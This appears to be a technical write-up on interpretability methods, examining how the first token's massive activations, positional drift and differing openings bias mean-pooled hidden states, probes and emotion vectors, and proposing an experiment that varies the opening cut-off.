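### The size of the first token's contribution

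Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured the largest coordinates in two versions of a one-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with gated attention and one without. In the ungated version, the largest value was 17,536, at the first token in layer 8. This token alone adds about 34 to that coordinate's average over 512 tokens. The largest value anywhere in the gated version was 378, which would add only 0.7. The gap was smaller in Pythia-410M, which they trained with and without gates. Its largest values, in the layer where they peaked, were 643.0 without gates and 157.4 with them, which would add 1.3 and 0.3 to a 512-token average.

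*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the best figures for ordinary coordinates in the same hidden states. For the last two columns below, we assume that the largest value is at the first token.

| Model | Largest value | Median value | Added to a mean over 512 tokens | Added to a mean over 20 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 131 |
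| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 63 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 13.9 | 355 |

Even in an average over 512 tokens, the first token adds between 6 and 46 times the median value. The ratio of the largest value to the median gives the number of tokens at which the first token's contribution shrinks to the size of an ordinary coordinate. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, found ratios of 83 in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in one with 12 billion. The first token's contribution would shrink to that size after only 83 tokens in the smallest model but about 3,200 in the largest, so experiments on very small models can make the problem look minor. The ratios were highest in the middle layers, which people often use for probes.

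### When the first token cancels out

A large contribution does no harm if it is the same in every text and the method subtracts it. Let $v$ now stand for the first token's whole hidden state, and let $c$ be the average of the other tokens in a text. The text's average is

$$\bar h = \frac{v}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,c.$$

If all texts have the same length and $v$ is the same in all of them, $v/N$ cancels exactly in a difference-of-means vector. If one class has texts of 20 tokens and the other has texts of 60, what remains is

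$$\frac{v}{20} - \frac{v}{60} = \frac{v}{30}.$$

LLaMA2-7B's largest value contributes 87 to the average in a coordinate where the median is 0.2. The averaged vector points mostly along $v$, and a probe that uses this vector measures mainly how short a text is.

Matching the average length of the two classes doesn't prevent this, because the average of $1/N$ can still differ. Suppose every text in one class has 40 tokens, while half the texts in the other have 20 and half have 60. Both classes average 40 tokens, but the average of $1/N$ is 0.025 in the first and 0.033 in the second. The class averages therefore differ by $v/120$, or about 22 in the same coordinate. Matching texts one by one, or cutting them all to the same length, is safer.

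For seven of the concepts in PoolBench, Agarwal rewrote passages to remove the concept and required each pair to differ in length by at most 25 tokens. For passages of 300 and 325 tokens, the remaining difference is $v/3{,}900$, which is 0.7 for LLaMA2-7B's largest value. This is negligible if some rewrites are longer and others shorter, but it could add up if removing words such as "perhaps" always made the passages shorter. The same limit would be far too loose for short texts, since the difference is $v/36$ for passages of 20 and 45 tokens.

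The first token's hidden state is also only approximately constant in models without a BOS token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B's largest activation averaged 2,556.8 across 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141.0. If the first tokens of 20-token texts vary this much, the texts' averaged hidden states will have a standard deviation of about 7 in that coordinate. With 100 texts in each class, the class means would typically differ by about 1 by chance, which is five times the median activation. This variation seems to carry no useful information, since perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 when Sun and colleagues fixed the massive activations at their average values. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite.

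Outliers at punctuation can make the class averages differ even when the texts have the same length. If one class consists of headlines without periods and the other of full sentences, an activation of 800 at the period adds 40 to a 20-token average in only the second class. A probe built from these averages would partly detect periods.

### Positional drift and different openings

The positional component in tokens after the first also cancels only when the texts have the same length. If it fades quickly over the opening tokens, its sum over tokens is nearly the same in every text longer than a few tokens, so its contribution to the average shrinks as $1/N$, like the first token's.

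A coordinate that drifts steadily along the text, like those that Yu and colleagues found, behaves differently. If its value at position $t$ is $gt$, its average from position $k$ to position $N$ is

$$\frac{1}{N-k+1}\sum_{t=k}^{N} gt = \frac{g\,(k+N)}{2}.$$

The averages for texts of 20 and 60 tokens differ by $20g$ for any value of $k$, so leaving out the opening does not reduce the difference due to length. The contribution also grows with length, so using long texts to reduce the effect of the first token can make this contribution larger.

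Openings that differ between the classes cause a problem even when the texts are the same length. Suppose complaints usually begin with "I am writing to" and thank-you notes with "Hi everyone, just". If the first five hidden states differ between the classes by an average of $D$, they add $D/10$ to the difference of means in 50-token texts. The probe may then detect the opening instead of the complaint. Leaving these five tokens out of the average removes their hidden states, but later tokens can still attend to the opening and copy information from it. Using the same range of openings in both classes solves the problem more completely.

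In a decoder, an instruction shared by every text has the same hidden states each time if it comes before the text. These states add the same total to every sum, so they cancel in the difference between two averages if the lengths match. Averaging only over the tokens after the instruction excludes these states at any length, and also leaves out the first token of the input.

### Cosine similarity, difference-of-means vectors and trained classifiers

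Cosine similarity is the most exposed of the common methods because it doesn't subtract what the texts have in common. Take a first-token vector of length 3,000, roughly the scale in LLaMA2-7B, and suppose the remaining tokens of each text contribute a vector of length 20. If these contributions are at right angles to each other and to the first token's vector, two texts of equal length have a cosine similarity of

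$$\frac{(3000/N)^2}{(3000/N)^2 + 20^2}.$$

| Length of both texts | Cosine similarity of two unrelated texts |
| --- | --- |
| 20 tokens | 0.98 |
| 60 tokens | 0.86 |
| 150 tokens | 0.50 |
| 500 tokens | 0.08 |

Two short texts therefore look nearly identical whatever they are about. Matching lengths doesn't help unless one also subtracts the average over all texts.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that a few dimensions could make cosine similarity uninformative in older models. It tested three corrections: standardizing each coordinate, removing the directions in which the vectors vary most, and replacing each value with its rank among the vector's coordinates. Ranking puts a value of 2,622 only one step above the next largest. Correcting for these dimensions brought the similarity scores closer to human judgments of word similarity, so the models had represented the words better than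 the uncorrected scores suggested.

A difference-of-means vector subtracts what the classes share, but ignores how much each coordinate varies within a class. A trained classifier can take this variation into account. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* describes a family of directions that connects the two approaches:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

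where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, coordinates that vary a lot within a class count for less.

A small example shows how much this can matter for averages. Suppose an outlier coordinate differs between the classes by 10 and has a standard deviation of 20 within each class because text lengths vary. A content coordinate differs by 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the results are:

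| Direction | Weights (outlier, content) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 10, 1 | 0.64 |
| $w_\lambda$ with $\lambda = 0$ | 0.025, 4 | 0.93 |
| Content coordinate only | 0, 1 | 0.92 |

The outlier makes the difference of means nearly useless but hardly affects the adjusted direction. Without the outlier, the difference of means works almost as well as the adjusted direction.

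Trained classifiers sometimes use the outlier, however. Most are trained with a penalty that keeps their weights small, which favours large coordinates. A coordinate that differs by 10 needs a weight of only 0.1 to change the score by 1, while a coordinate that differs by 1 needs a weight of 1, for which a squared penalty is 100 times as large. The right penalty strength $\lambda$ also depends on the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports an average within-class variance of about 0.01 per coordinate for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 for Gemma-3-12B, so the same $\lambda$ would have very different effects in the two models.

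If length predicts the class in the training data, even an ideal probe will use it. The probe will then score well on test data with the same difference in length, and only a test set in which the classes have matched lengths will show that it relies on length.

Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate instead of the average. A large positive value at the first token then appears in full in every text's representation, whatever the text's length, and a large negative value disappears. But longer texts have more chances to produce a high value in each of the other coordinates. If the tokens' values are independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for 20 tokens and 2.3 for 60. Max pooling may therefore spread information about length over thousands of coordinates.

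### Applying an averaged probe to single tokens

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) computes mean-pooled probe scores token by token, so the scores can also be shown as a heat map over the text. The scores for individual tokens can be misleading if the probe's direction and threshold come from averages.

Suppose the probe puts a weight of 0.2 on a coordinate where the first token has the value 2,622 and other tokens are near zero. In a 512-token average, this coordinate adds 1.0 to the score, so a threshold chosen on such averages is 1.0 too high for ordinary tokens. The first token gets 524 from this coordinate in every text, so on a heat map it would look like by far the strongest evidence for the concept.

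Averaging also hides how noisy single-token scores are. Suppose the mean scores of the two classes are 1 above and 1 below the threshold, and token scores have a standard deviation of 5 within each class. If the tokens are independent, the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probe misclassifies about 2 percent of texts. The same probe misclassifies 42 percent of single tokens. Leaving out the first token corrects the threshold but doesn't reduce this noise. Choosing a new threshold on single tokens, or averaging over short windows, would make the scores easier to interpret.

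### Probes on raw and standardized hidden states

Kim and colleagues tested how massive activations affect probe training. They trained a linear probe at each layer of the gated and ungated Qwen models to predict the next token from a single token's hidden state, using WikiText-2 texts of up to 128 tokens. They compared the probes' average prediction loss (cross-entropy) on raw hidden states and on standardized ones, where each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and repeated the tests without the first token.

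| Hidden states | Training | Result for the ungated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | One epoch, learning rate 0.001 | Much worse than the gated model in layers 8 to 28, and worse than a uniform guess |
| Standardized | One epoch, learning rate 0.001 | Large gap mostly gone, with a smaller gap in layers 8 to 17 that disappears without the first token |
| Standardized | Up to five epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | About as good as the gated model at all depths, with or without the first token |

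Giving every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary the same probability yields a cross-entropy of 11.9, so the raw probes did worse than probes that had learned nothing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the information was present but hard for the probes to learn. Their argument is convincing because a linear probe can compute anything from raw coordinates that it can compute from standardized ones, using different weights and a different constant.

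The size of the outlier explains the difficulty. In plain gradient descent, the largest safe step for a weight depends on the average square of its coordinate. If one token in 128 has the value 17,536 and the rest are around 1, the average square is about 2.4 million, compared with 1 for an ordinary coordinate. A step small enough for the outlier coordinate is far too small for the probe to learn anything from the others in one epoch.

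Standardizing reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the outlier is at one token in 128, standardizing turns it into a value of about 11, however large it was. This probably explains why a small gap remained until Kim and colleagues left out the first token or trained for longer. Standardizing also shrinks the ordinary values in that coordinate to almost nothing, because they are tiny compared with the outlier.

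If all texts have the same length, the first token adds a constant to every average, and standardizing removes it by subtracting the mean. If lengths vary, the outlier coordinate mainly measures text length, and standardizing rescales it to a standard deviation of 1. It then no longer dominates the other coordinates, but a classifier can still use it. The experiment supports standardizing before training a probe, but doesn't show that standardized averages are free of length effects.

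### Document embeddings that favour the opening

An embedding can also depend too much on the opening of a text even without a causal mask or massive activations. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) studied two multilingual encoders, mGTE, which represents a document by the hidden state of its start token, and jina-v3, which averages all the hidden states.

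They joined three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each into one document and used every possible order of the articles. For each position, they measured the cosine similarity between the document's embedding and the separate embedding of the article at that position. Because each article appeared at every position, its content could not explain the differences between positions.

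In both models and all six languages, documents were most similar to their first article. The second and third articles usually had the lowest similarity. The effect was weaker in English and Chinese. In documents with mixed languages, English articles kept a high similarity even at later positions.

Here the document's embedding contains too much of the opening article, which is much longer than the few tokens people usually leave out of an average. Missing context can't explain this, since early tokens in an encoder have as much context as later ones. Springer and colleagues describe the opposite problem, where early hidden states omit what comes later.

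In mGTE, the start token attended more to the first 128 tokens than to any later block of that size. Schuhmacher and colleagues corrected this by giving each block the same total attention in selected layers, while keeping the relative weights within each block. The articles then differed less in how similar they were to the document. They note that the attention pattern only partly matches the bias. The correction also applies only to the start token, so it doesn't explain why jina-v3 has the same bias.

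In a second measurement of jina-v3, Schuhmacher and colleagues averaged each article's hidden states within the document and compared this average with an embedding of the article on its own. The difference was smallest for the first article and grew progressively for later ones. An article embedded on its own starts at the first position, so later articles differ from their separate versions in position as well as surrounding text. Part of their apparent loss of meaning could therefore be a change in the positional component.

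The documents are also not all independent of each other. For example, the 1,080 five-article documents are nine sets of articles, each arranged in 120 orders. But the same pattern appears across languages and document lengths, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What each remedy removes

Most remedies target only one of the ways in which early tokens affect an average. The table compares their effects on averages from decoders.

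| Remedy | Outlier at the first token | Outlier at a later period | Slow positional drift | Openings that differ by class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out the first token | Removed | Remains | Remains | Mostly remain |
| Leave out the first $k$ tokens | Removed | Removed only within the first $k$ | Remains | Removed, except for their influence on later tokens |
| Subtract the mean at each position | Removed | Mostly remains | Removed | Remain |
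| Scale each token to length one | Much smaller | Much smaller | Mostly remains | Remain |
| Standardize each coordinate | Rescaled | Rescaled | Rescaled | Remain |
| Project out components of neutral texts | Removed if the components include it | Usually removed with it | Removed if the components include it | Mostly remain |
| Learn the pooling weights | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training | May have more influence |

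Leaving out the first token removes all massive activations in some models but not in others. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found them only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. In LLaMA2-7B, they also found them at the first period or newline. In Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also found them at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". In Mixtral, most of these tokens were in the early part of 4,096-token texts, so leaving out more of the opening would remove some. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated words can also attract about as much attention as the first token, possibly because they too have large norms.

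**Subtracting position means** removes both the first-token outlier and the drift, but the result depends on which texts are used to estimate the means. If one class has 20-token texts and the other has 60-token texts, only the longer class has hidden states at positions 21 to 60. Subtracting the means at those positions would remove that class's own signal from two thirds of its tokens. Estimating the means from neutral texts avoids this, but those texts should resemble the texts of interest. Song and Zhong found that the relative size of the positional component in Llama 2 ranged from 0.07 on WikiText to 0.21 on GitHub code.

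Scaling each token's vector to length 1 before averaging shrinks the first token's effect on the average. Its contribution still differs by one thirtieth of its vector between texts of 20 and 60 tokens, but that vector now has length 1 instead of thousands. A classifier might still detect the difference, since *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* found that first and later tokens occupy linearly separable subspaces after the first attention layer. Scaling also removes differences in length between ordinary vectors. Those differences may be useful, because more informative tokens tended to have longer vectors in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

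**Projecting out neutral components** means finding the main directions in which neutral texts vary and subtracting the part of each vector that lies along them. Subtracting a single direction may remove outliers at several positions. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that, in language models adapted for speech recognition, later attention sinks pointed in almost the same direction as the BOS token from layer 2 onwards. In one example, the sinks were at positions 0, 20 and 21, so leaving out only the first token would have kept two of them.

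Projection can fail if the neutral texts all have the same length. Principal component analysis, the usual way to find the directions, first subtracts the average. With equal lengths, this subtraction removes the first token's contribution, so it doesn't appear among the components. The projection then leaves the outlier in place, where it affects results on texts of different lengths. Computing the components from single tokens, or from neutral texts of varied length, avoids this. Any projection also removes other content that lies along the same direction.

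Attention pooling, one of the methods in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scores each token with a learned query vector, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and classifies the weighted average of the hidden states. Massive activations make the weights very sensitive to small changes in the query. If one coordinate of the first token's hidden state is 2,622, a query entry of −0.01 on that coordinate lowers the token's score by 26 and makes its weight practically zero. An entry of +0.01 instead gives nearly all the weight to the first token, whose hidden state is about the same in every text.

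*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also describes covariance pooling, which averages products of pairs of coordinates to capture how they vary together. This squares the outlier before averaging it, so a value of 2,622 adds about 13,400 to a 512-token average, compared with 5.1 in an ordinary mean. Leaving out or clipping outliers matters much more with this method, unless earlier processing has already removed them.

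Learned weights helped in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which trained probes to classify short stories from a small model's hidden states. Plain averaging did poorly, probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens. Softmax weights often concentrated on a single token. Weights that were a linear function of each hidden state, without softmax, worked best by far. This shows that some tokens were more useful than others, but the difference could have come from their words rather than their positions in the story.

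## Leaving out the opening tokens when building concept vectors

The best-known recent study to leave out the opening tokens is the April 2026 emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They averaged hidden states from the 50th token of each story onwards, and several later studies copied this cutoff.

### The extraction procedure

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. For each of 171 emotions, it wrote 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, giving 1,200 stories per emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its hidden states within each story, starting from the 50th token, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

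They averaged these vectors over all stories for an emotion $e$ and subtracted the mean across emotions to get a difference-of-means vector $u_e$. They also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough of the top principal components to explain 50 percent of the variance, and projected these out of $u_e$ to get the final emotion vector.

They added the last step because features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings. This step made the readings less noisy from token to token, but the qualitative findings also held without it.

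The study's stated reason for starting at the 50th token is that the emotional content "should be apparent" by then. The description of the procedure doesn't mention position, syntax or attention sinks, so it would be a mistake to cite the study as evidence that early tokens are mostly syntactic.

The rule can leave out a large part of a short story. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used a similar prompt in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, and one of their two sets of stories averaged 144 words. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 190 tokens, so the first 49 make up 26 percent of an average story and about 45 percent of the shortest one, which has 81 words.

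### What the cut changes in this procedure

If the openings contain no information about the emotion, leaving them out should hardly change the direction of the vectors. Suppose the first 49 tokens of every 190-token story have the same average hidden state for all emotions. Subtracting the mean across emotions then removes the openings' contribution, so including them only multiplies each $u_e$ by 141/190, or 0.74. This shortens the vectors without changing the angles between them. The openings would also add some random variation, but averaging over 1,200 stories would remove most of it.

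The first token's massive activation also mostly cancels with this many stories. Suppose story lengths vary by about 20 percent around 190 tokens, and the first token has a value of 2,622 in one coordinate, as in LLaMA2-7B. Chance differences in length between emotions then shift that coordinate's average by about 0.08 with 1,200 stories per emotion and by about 0.9 with nine. The median value in that model is 0.2, so the shift is small with 1,200 stories but large with nine. If the stories for one emotion were consistently 5 percent shorter, the average would rise by about 0.7 regardless of the number of stories.

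Leaving out the opening tokens could matter more if the openings differ between emotions, because it would remove part of that confound along with any real emotional content in the first sentences.

A script that applies the rule also has to handle texts shorter than 50 tokens. If it averages all the tokens of a short text but only the later tokens of a long one, only the short texts contribute a first token. If a tenth of the texts in one class had 45 tokens, the same first-token value of 2,622 would add about 6 to that class's mean. Discarding every text under 60 tokens avoids this and guarantees at least 11 tokens per average, though it may remove more texts from one class than from another.

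Skipping a fixed number of tokens also removes different amounts of text in different models. A tokenizer with a large vocabulary splits fewer words into pieces, so its 50th token comes later in the story.

### Replications that keep the rule

In September 2026, Hollowell repeated the procedure with Gemma 2 27B, a model without instruction tuning, using 205,200 new stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the same design (*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*). The main direction in which the emotion vectors varied correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), compared with the 0.81 that Sofroniew and colleagues had found for Claude.

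Hollowell says the emotional content is "reliably established" by the 50th token. This is a stronger claim than the original one, and the paper's check of the stories doesn't test it. Hollowell read 300 whole stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, but did not judge how soon it appeared. Leftover formatting could be another reason to skip the opening, but Hollowell found generation errors in only 0.09 percent of the stories and removed them.

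In October, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the work to six Gemma 2 models and kept the same rule. The correlations with valence ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also started at position 50 for stories, citing Sofroniew and colleagues, but averaged over all visual tokens for images. Text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, and the different pooling rules may explain a small part of why these were so low.

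Keeping the rule makes sense in a replication, because changing both the rule and the model would make any difference in results harder to explain. But it means that agreement between these studies is not evidence that the rule helps.

One of Hollowell's control experiments is relevant to the reason for leaving out the opening tokens. It used emotion vectors built from token embeddings, averaged from the 50th token onwards, without running any of the model's layers. The table compares these vectors with those from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. Arousal is how activated an emotion is, so "furious" is high and "calm" is low.

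| Source of the vectors | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token embeddings | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Hidden states at layer 31 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Gemma 2's token embeddings contain neither context nor position, so much of the valence result comes from which words the stories use. Building the same vectors from only the first 49 tokens would therefore show whether openings contain fewer emotional words, as assumed in the stated reason for the cut. Arousal depends much more on what the layers compute, so missing context at early tokens could affect it more.

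Removing neutral components can have a large effect by itself. With token embeddings from the smaller Gemma 2 models, Hollowell found correlations with valence of 0.03 to 0.07 before this step and about 0.5 after it. An experiment on leaving out opening tokens should therefore report results with and without this step.

### A replication with no stated cut-off

Van der Ben and colleagues extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They describe averaging hidden states "across tokens and stories" and mention no cut-off, so they appear to have used every token. However, they say they followed Sofroniew and colleagues, so their code might still leave out the opening tokens.

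Their highest correlations with valence were 0.76 for Apertus-8B and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B, close to the 0.81 for Claude. This suggests one can recover valence without leaving out the opening. But these are the best results over 31 and 40 layers, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues reported the correlation at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The last column of the table gives the results at that depth, with a range where van der Ben and colleagues used two sets of stories.

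| Model | Tokens averaged | Stories per emotion | Valence, best layer | Valence, two thirds of the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From the 50th | 1,200 | – | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | From the 50th | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Apertus-8B | Apparently all | 9 | 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apparently all | 9 | 0.83 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

Two thirds of the way through the layers, the models with the cut do better, and Gemma-4-E4B shows almost no correlation. Which rule looks better can therefore depend on the layer. Arousal also looks worse without the cut, at no more than 0.45 in either model versus 0.66 in Claude. However, it was no more than about 0.21 with the stories that Apertus-8B wrote, so the choice of stories clearly matters too.

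The studies also used different models, numbers of stories, story authors and human ratings. The stories alone could produce a sizeable difference. Xing and colleagues compared emotion vectors from seven sets of stories and images in three models, and changing the set altered the relations between emotions more than changing the model did.

The results for Apertus-8B contain a possible sign of the first-token outlier. On the stories by Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation with valence fell from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.09 at layer 2, then stayed between 0.0894 and 0.0895 through layer 8. An emotional direction would be unlikely to keep almost exactly the same correlation across six more layers. A massive activation could produce this pattern, since it appears abruptly in an early layer and then hardly changes. Its contribution to an average depends on the length of the story, so the main direction of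 variation would rank the emotions by story length in all of these layers.

Van der Ben and colleagues instead conclude that valence emerges only around the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 27B, where Hollowell left out the first 49 tokens, the correlation was already around 0.5 in the early layers. However, the outlier explanation has a weakness, because removing the neutral components should have removed most of the outlier, provided the neutral stories varied in length. Repeating the Apertus-8B analysis without the first token would show whether the outlier is responsible.

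### Where the vectors respond most strongly

Hollowell also applied the finished vectors to 47,274 documents not used to build them and found the token where each vector read highest. For 52.6 percent of the 171 vectors, this token was a number, punctuation mark, function word or whitespace. The most common type was the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1" that one dataset uses in place of people's names.

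Among the 20 highest-scoring documents for each emotion, a total of 148 contained the emotion's own word, but the highest reading fell on that word in only nine of them. Related vectors tended to peak at the same place. For example, eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked at the same digit.

Part of this pattern is unrelated to emotion. Random directions peaked on the same kinds of tokens 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors in that test. Hollowell measured dot products without dividing by the length of each hidden state, so tokens with long hidden states are more likely to peak along any direction. Punctuation might also hold a summary of the preceding emotional passage, as in the earlier work on sentiment. Hollowell's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

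The passages around the peaks generally fit the emotion, so the vectors are better at finding emotional passages than exact words. Leaving out the story openings evidently doesn't prevent high readings on tokens with little meaning. But Hollowell classified the peaks by token type, not position, so the result doesn't show whether early tokens are more likely to give misleading readings.

### Averaging over responses, turns and single tokens

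Other researchers choose tokens by their role in the text. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) built difference-of-means vectors from 243 responses with a concept and 243 neutral ones, using every position from which the model predicts a response token. The first of these positions is the last token of the prompt, so all of them can attend to the whole prompt, and they exclude the input's first token unless the prompt is only one token long. However, the early positions come before most of the response, so their hidden states may not represent a concept that appears only later in it.

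The paper appears to average over all these positions together, which gives long responses more weight. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged within each story first, so every story had the same weight. If a concept tends to make responses longer, averaging over all positions together also gives more weight to whatever else long responses share.

An average over a whole conversation turn includes the chat template tokens as well as the words, and in the first turn it also includes the first token of the input. In later turns, even the opening words can attend to everything before them. Skipping the first 50 tokens of each turn would therefore remove tokens with little context from the first turn but tokens with plenty of context from the fifth, and it would remove a short reply completely.

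*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* averages only over the tokens that carry the concept, such as the answer to a question or the whole of a film review, and leaves out special tokens. This drops any BOS token but keeps the first words of the review. However, the paper estimates its directions at the last token and then applies them to the other tokens too. Taking the highest token score did worse than using the last token's score in every case, which the paper attributes to this mismatch.

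Some studies use the hidden state of only one token per text. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the token halfway through each story the model generates, or the last token of a passage it reads. Using the halfway token also avoids the opening, but with ten stories per emotion, each vector is based on only ten hidden states, so the words at those positions can strongly affect it.

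The best position may also depend on the concept. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which reads the final token by default, cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens of a prompt. The paper didn't test other positions, which it calls a known gap.

### An experiment that varies the cut-off

A brief search found no experiment that varies only the cut-off. PoolBench comes closest, but none of the 19 pooling rules that Agarwal compared leaves out a fixed number of opening tokens. One rule averages only the last 16 tokens, which leaves out about 95 percent of a 300-token passage. It did worse than the ordinary mean, which was among the best rules. Leaving out almost everything is therefore a bad idea, but this result is little evidence about the effect of leaving out 50 tokens.

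A proper test would use the same model, stories and layer throughout and start the average at position 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. This requires only one run of the model over the stories. If $S_k$ is the sum of a story's first $k$ hidden states, the average from position $k$ onwards is

$$\frac{S_T - S_{k-1}}{T-k+1}.$$

Storing these sums at each cut-off takes far less space than storing every hidden state. Hollowell's whole replication took about 30 hours using one GPU at a time, so the experiment should be feasible.

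Later cut-offs also leave fewer tokens to average, which could hide a benefit of removing the opening. The experiment should therefore include windows of equal size, along with a few other controls:

| Comparison | What an improvement would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| From position 2, against all tokens | The first token distorts the vectors |
| From position 50, against all tokens except those with very long hidden states | The other opening tokens also do harm |
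| Tokens 51 to 98, against tokens 2 to 49 | The later tokens are more useful, for whatever reason |
| The same two windows, using only token embeddings | The later words are more emotional |
| The opening after 50 tokens of varied neutral text, against the opening without them | Position or the outlier matters, apart from relevant context |
| From the first emotional sentence, against a fixed position | The cut should depend on content |

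Each story should have at least 150 tokens, so that even the latest cut-off leaves about 50. The neutral components should come from transcripts averaged with the same cut-off. The results should also include vectors with no components removed, because removing them could hide an outlier that a simpler method would leave in place.

The main measure should be how well the vectors identify emotions in new stories and in text by human writers. The correlation with valence ratings is less suitable on its own, because only 45 of the emotions have ratings in the set that Sofroniew and colleagues used. In Gemma 2 27B, the 95 percent confidence interval for this correlation was 0.54 to 0.85. Comparing the cut-offs on the same 45 emotions would reduce the uncertainty considerably. When Hollowell compared arousal correlations across models in this way, the standard errors were about a quarter of those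 from a test that treated the samples as independent.

The experiment should also compare vectors built from 1,200 stories per emotion with vectors built from nine. With 1,200, leaving out the opening tokens may make almost no difference, because the first token and the uninformative openings mostly cancel out. With nine, leaving out the first token could make a large difference, while leaving out the next 48 might help or hurt depending on what they contain.
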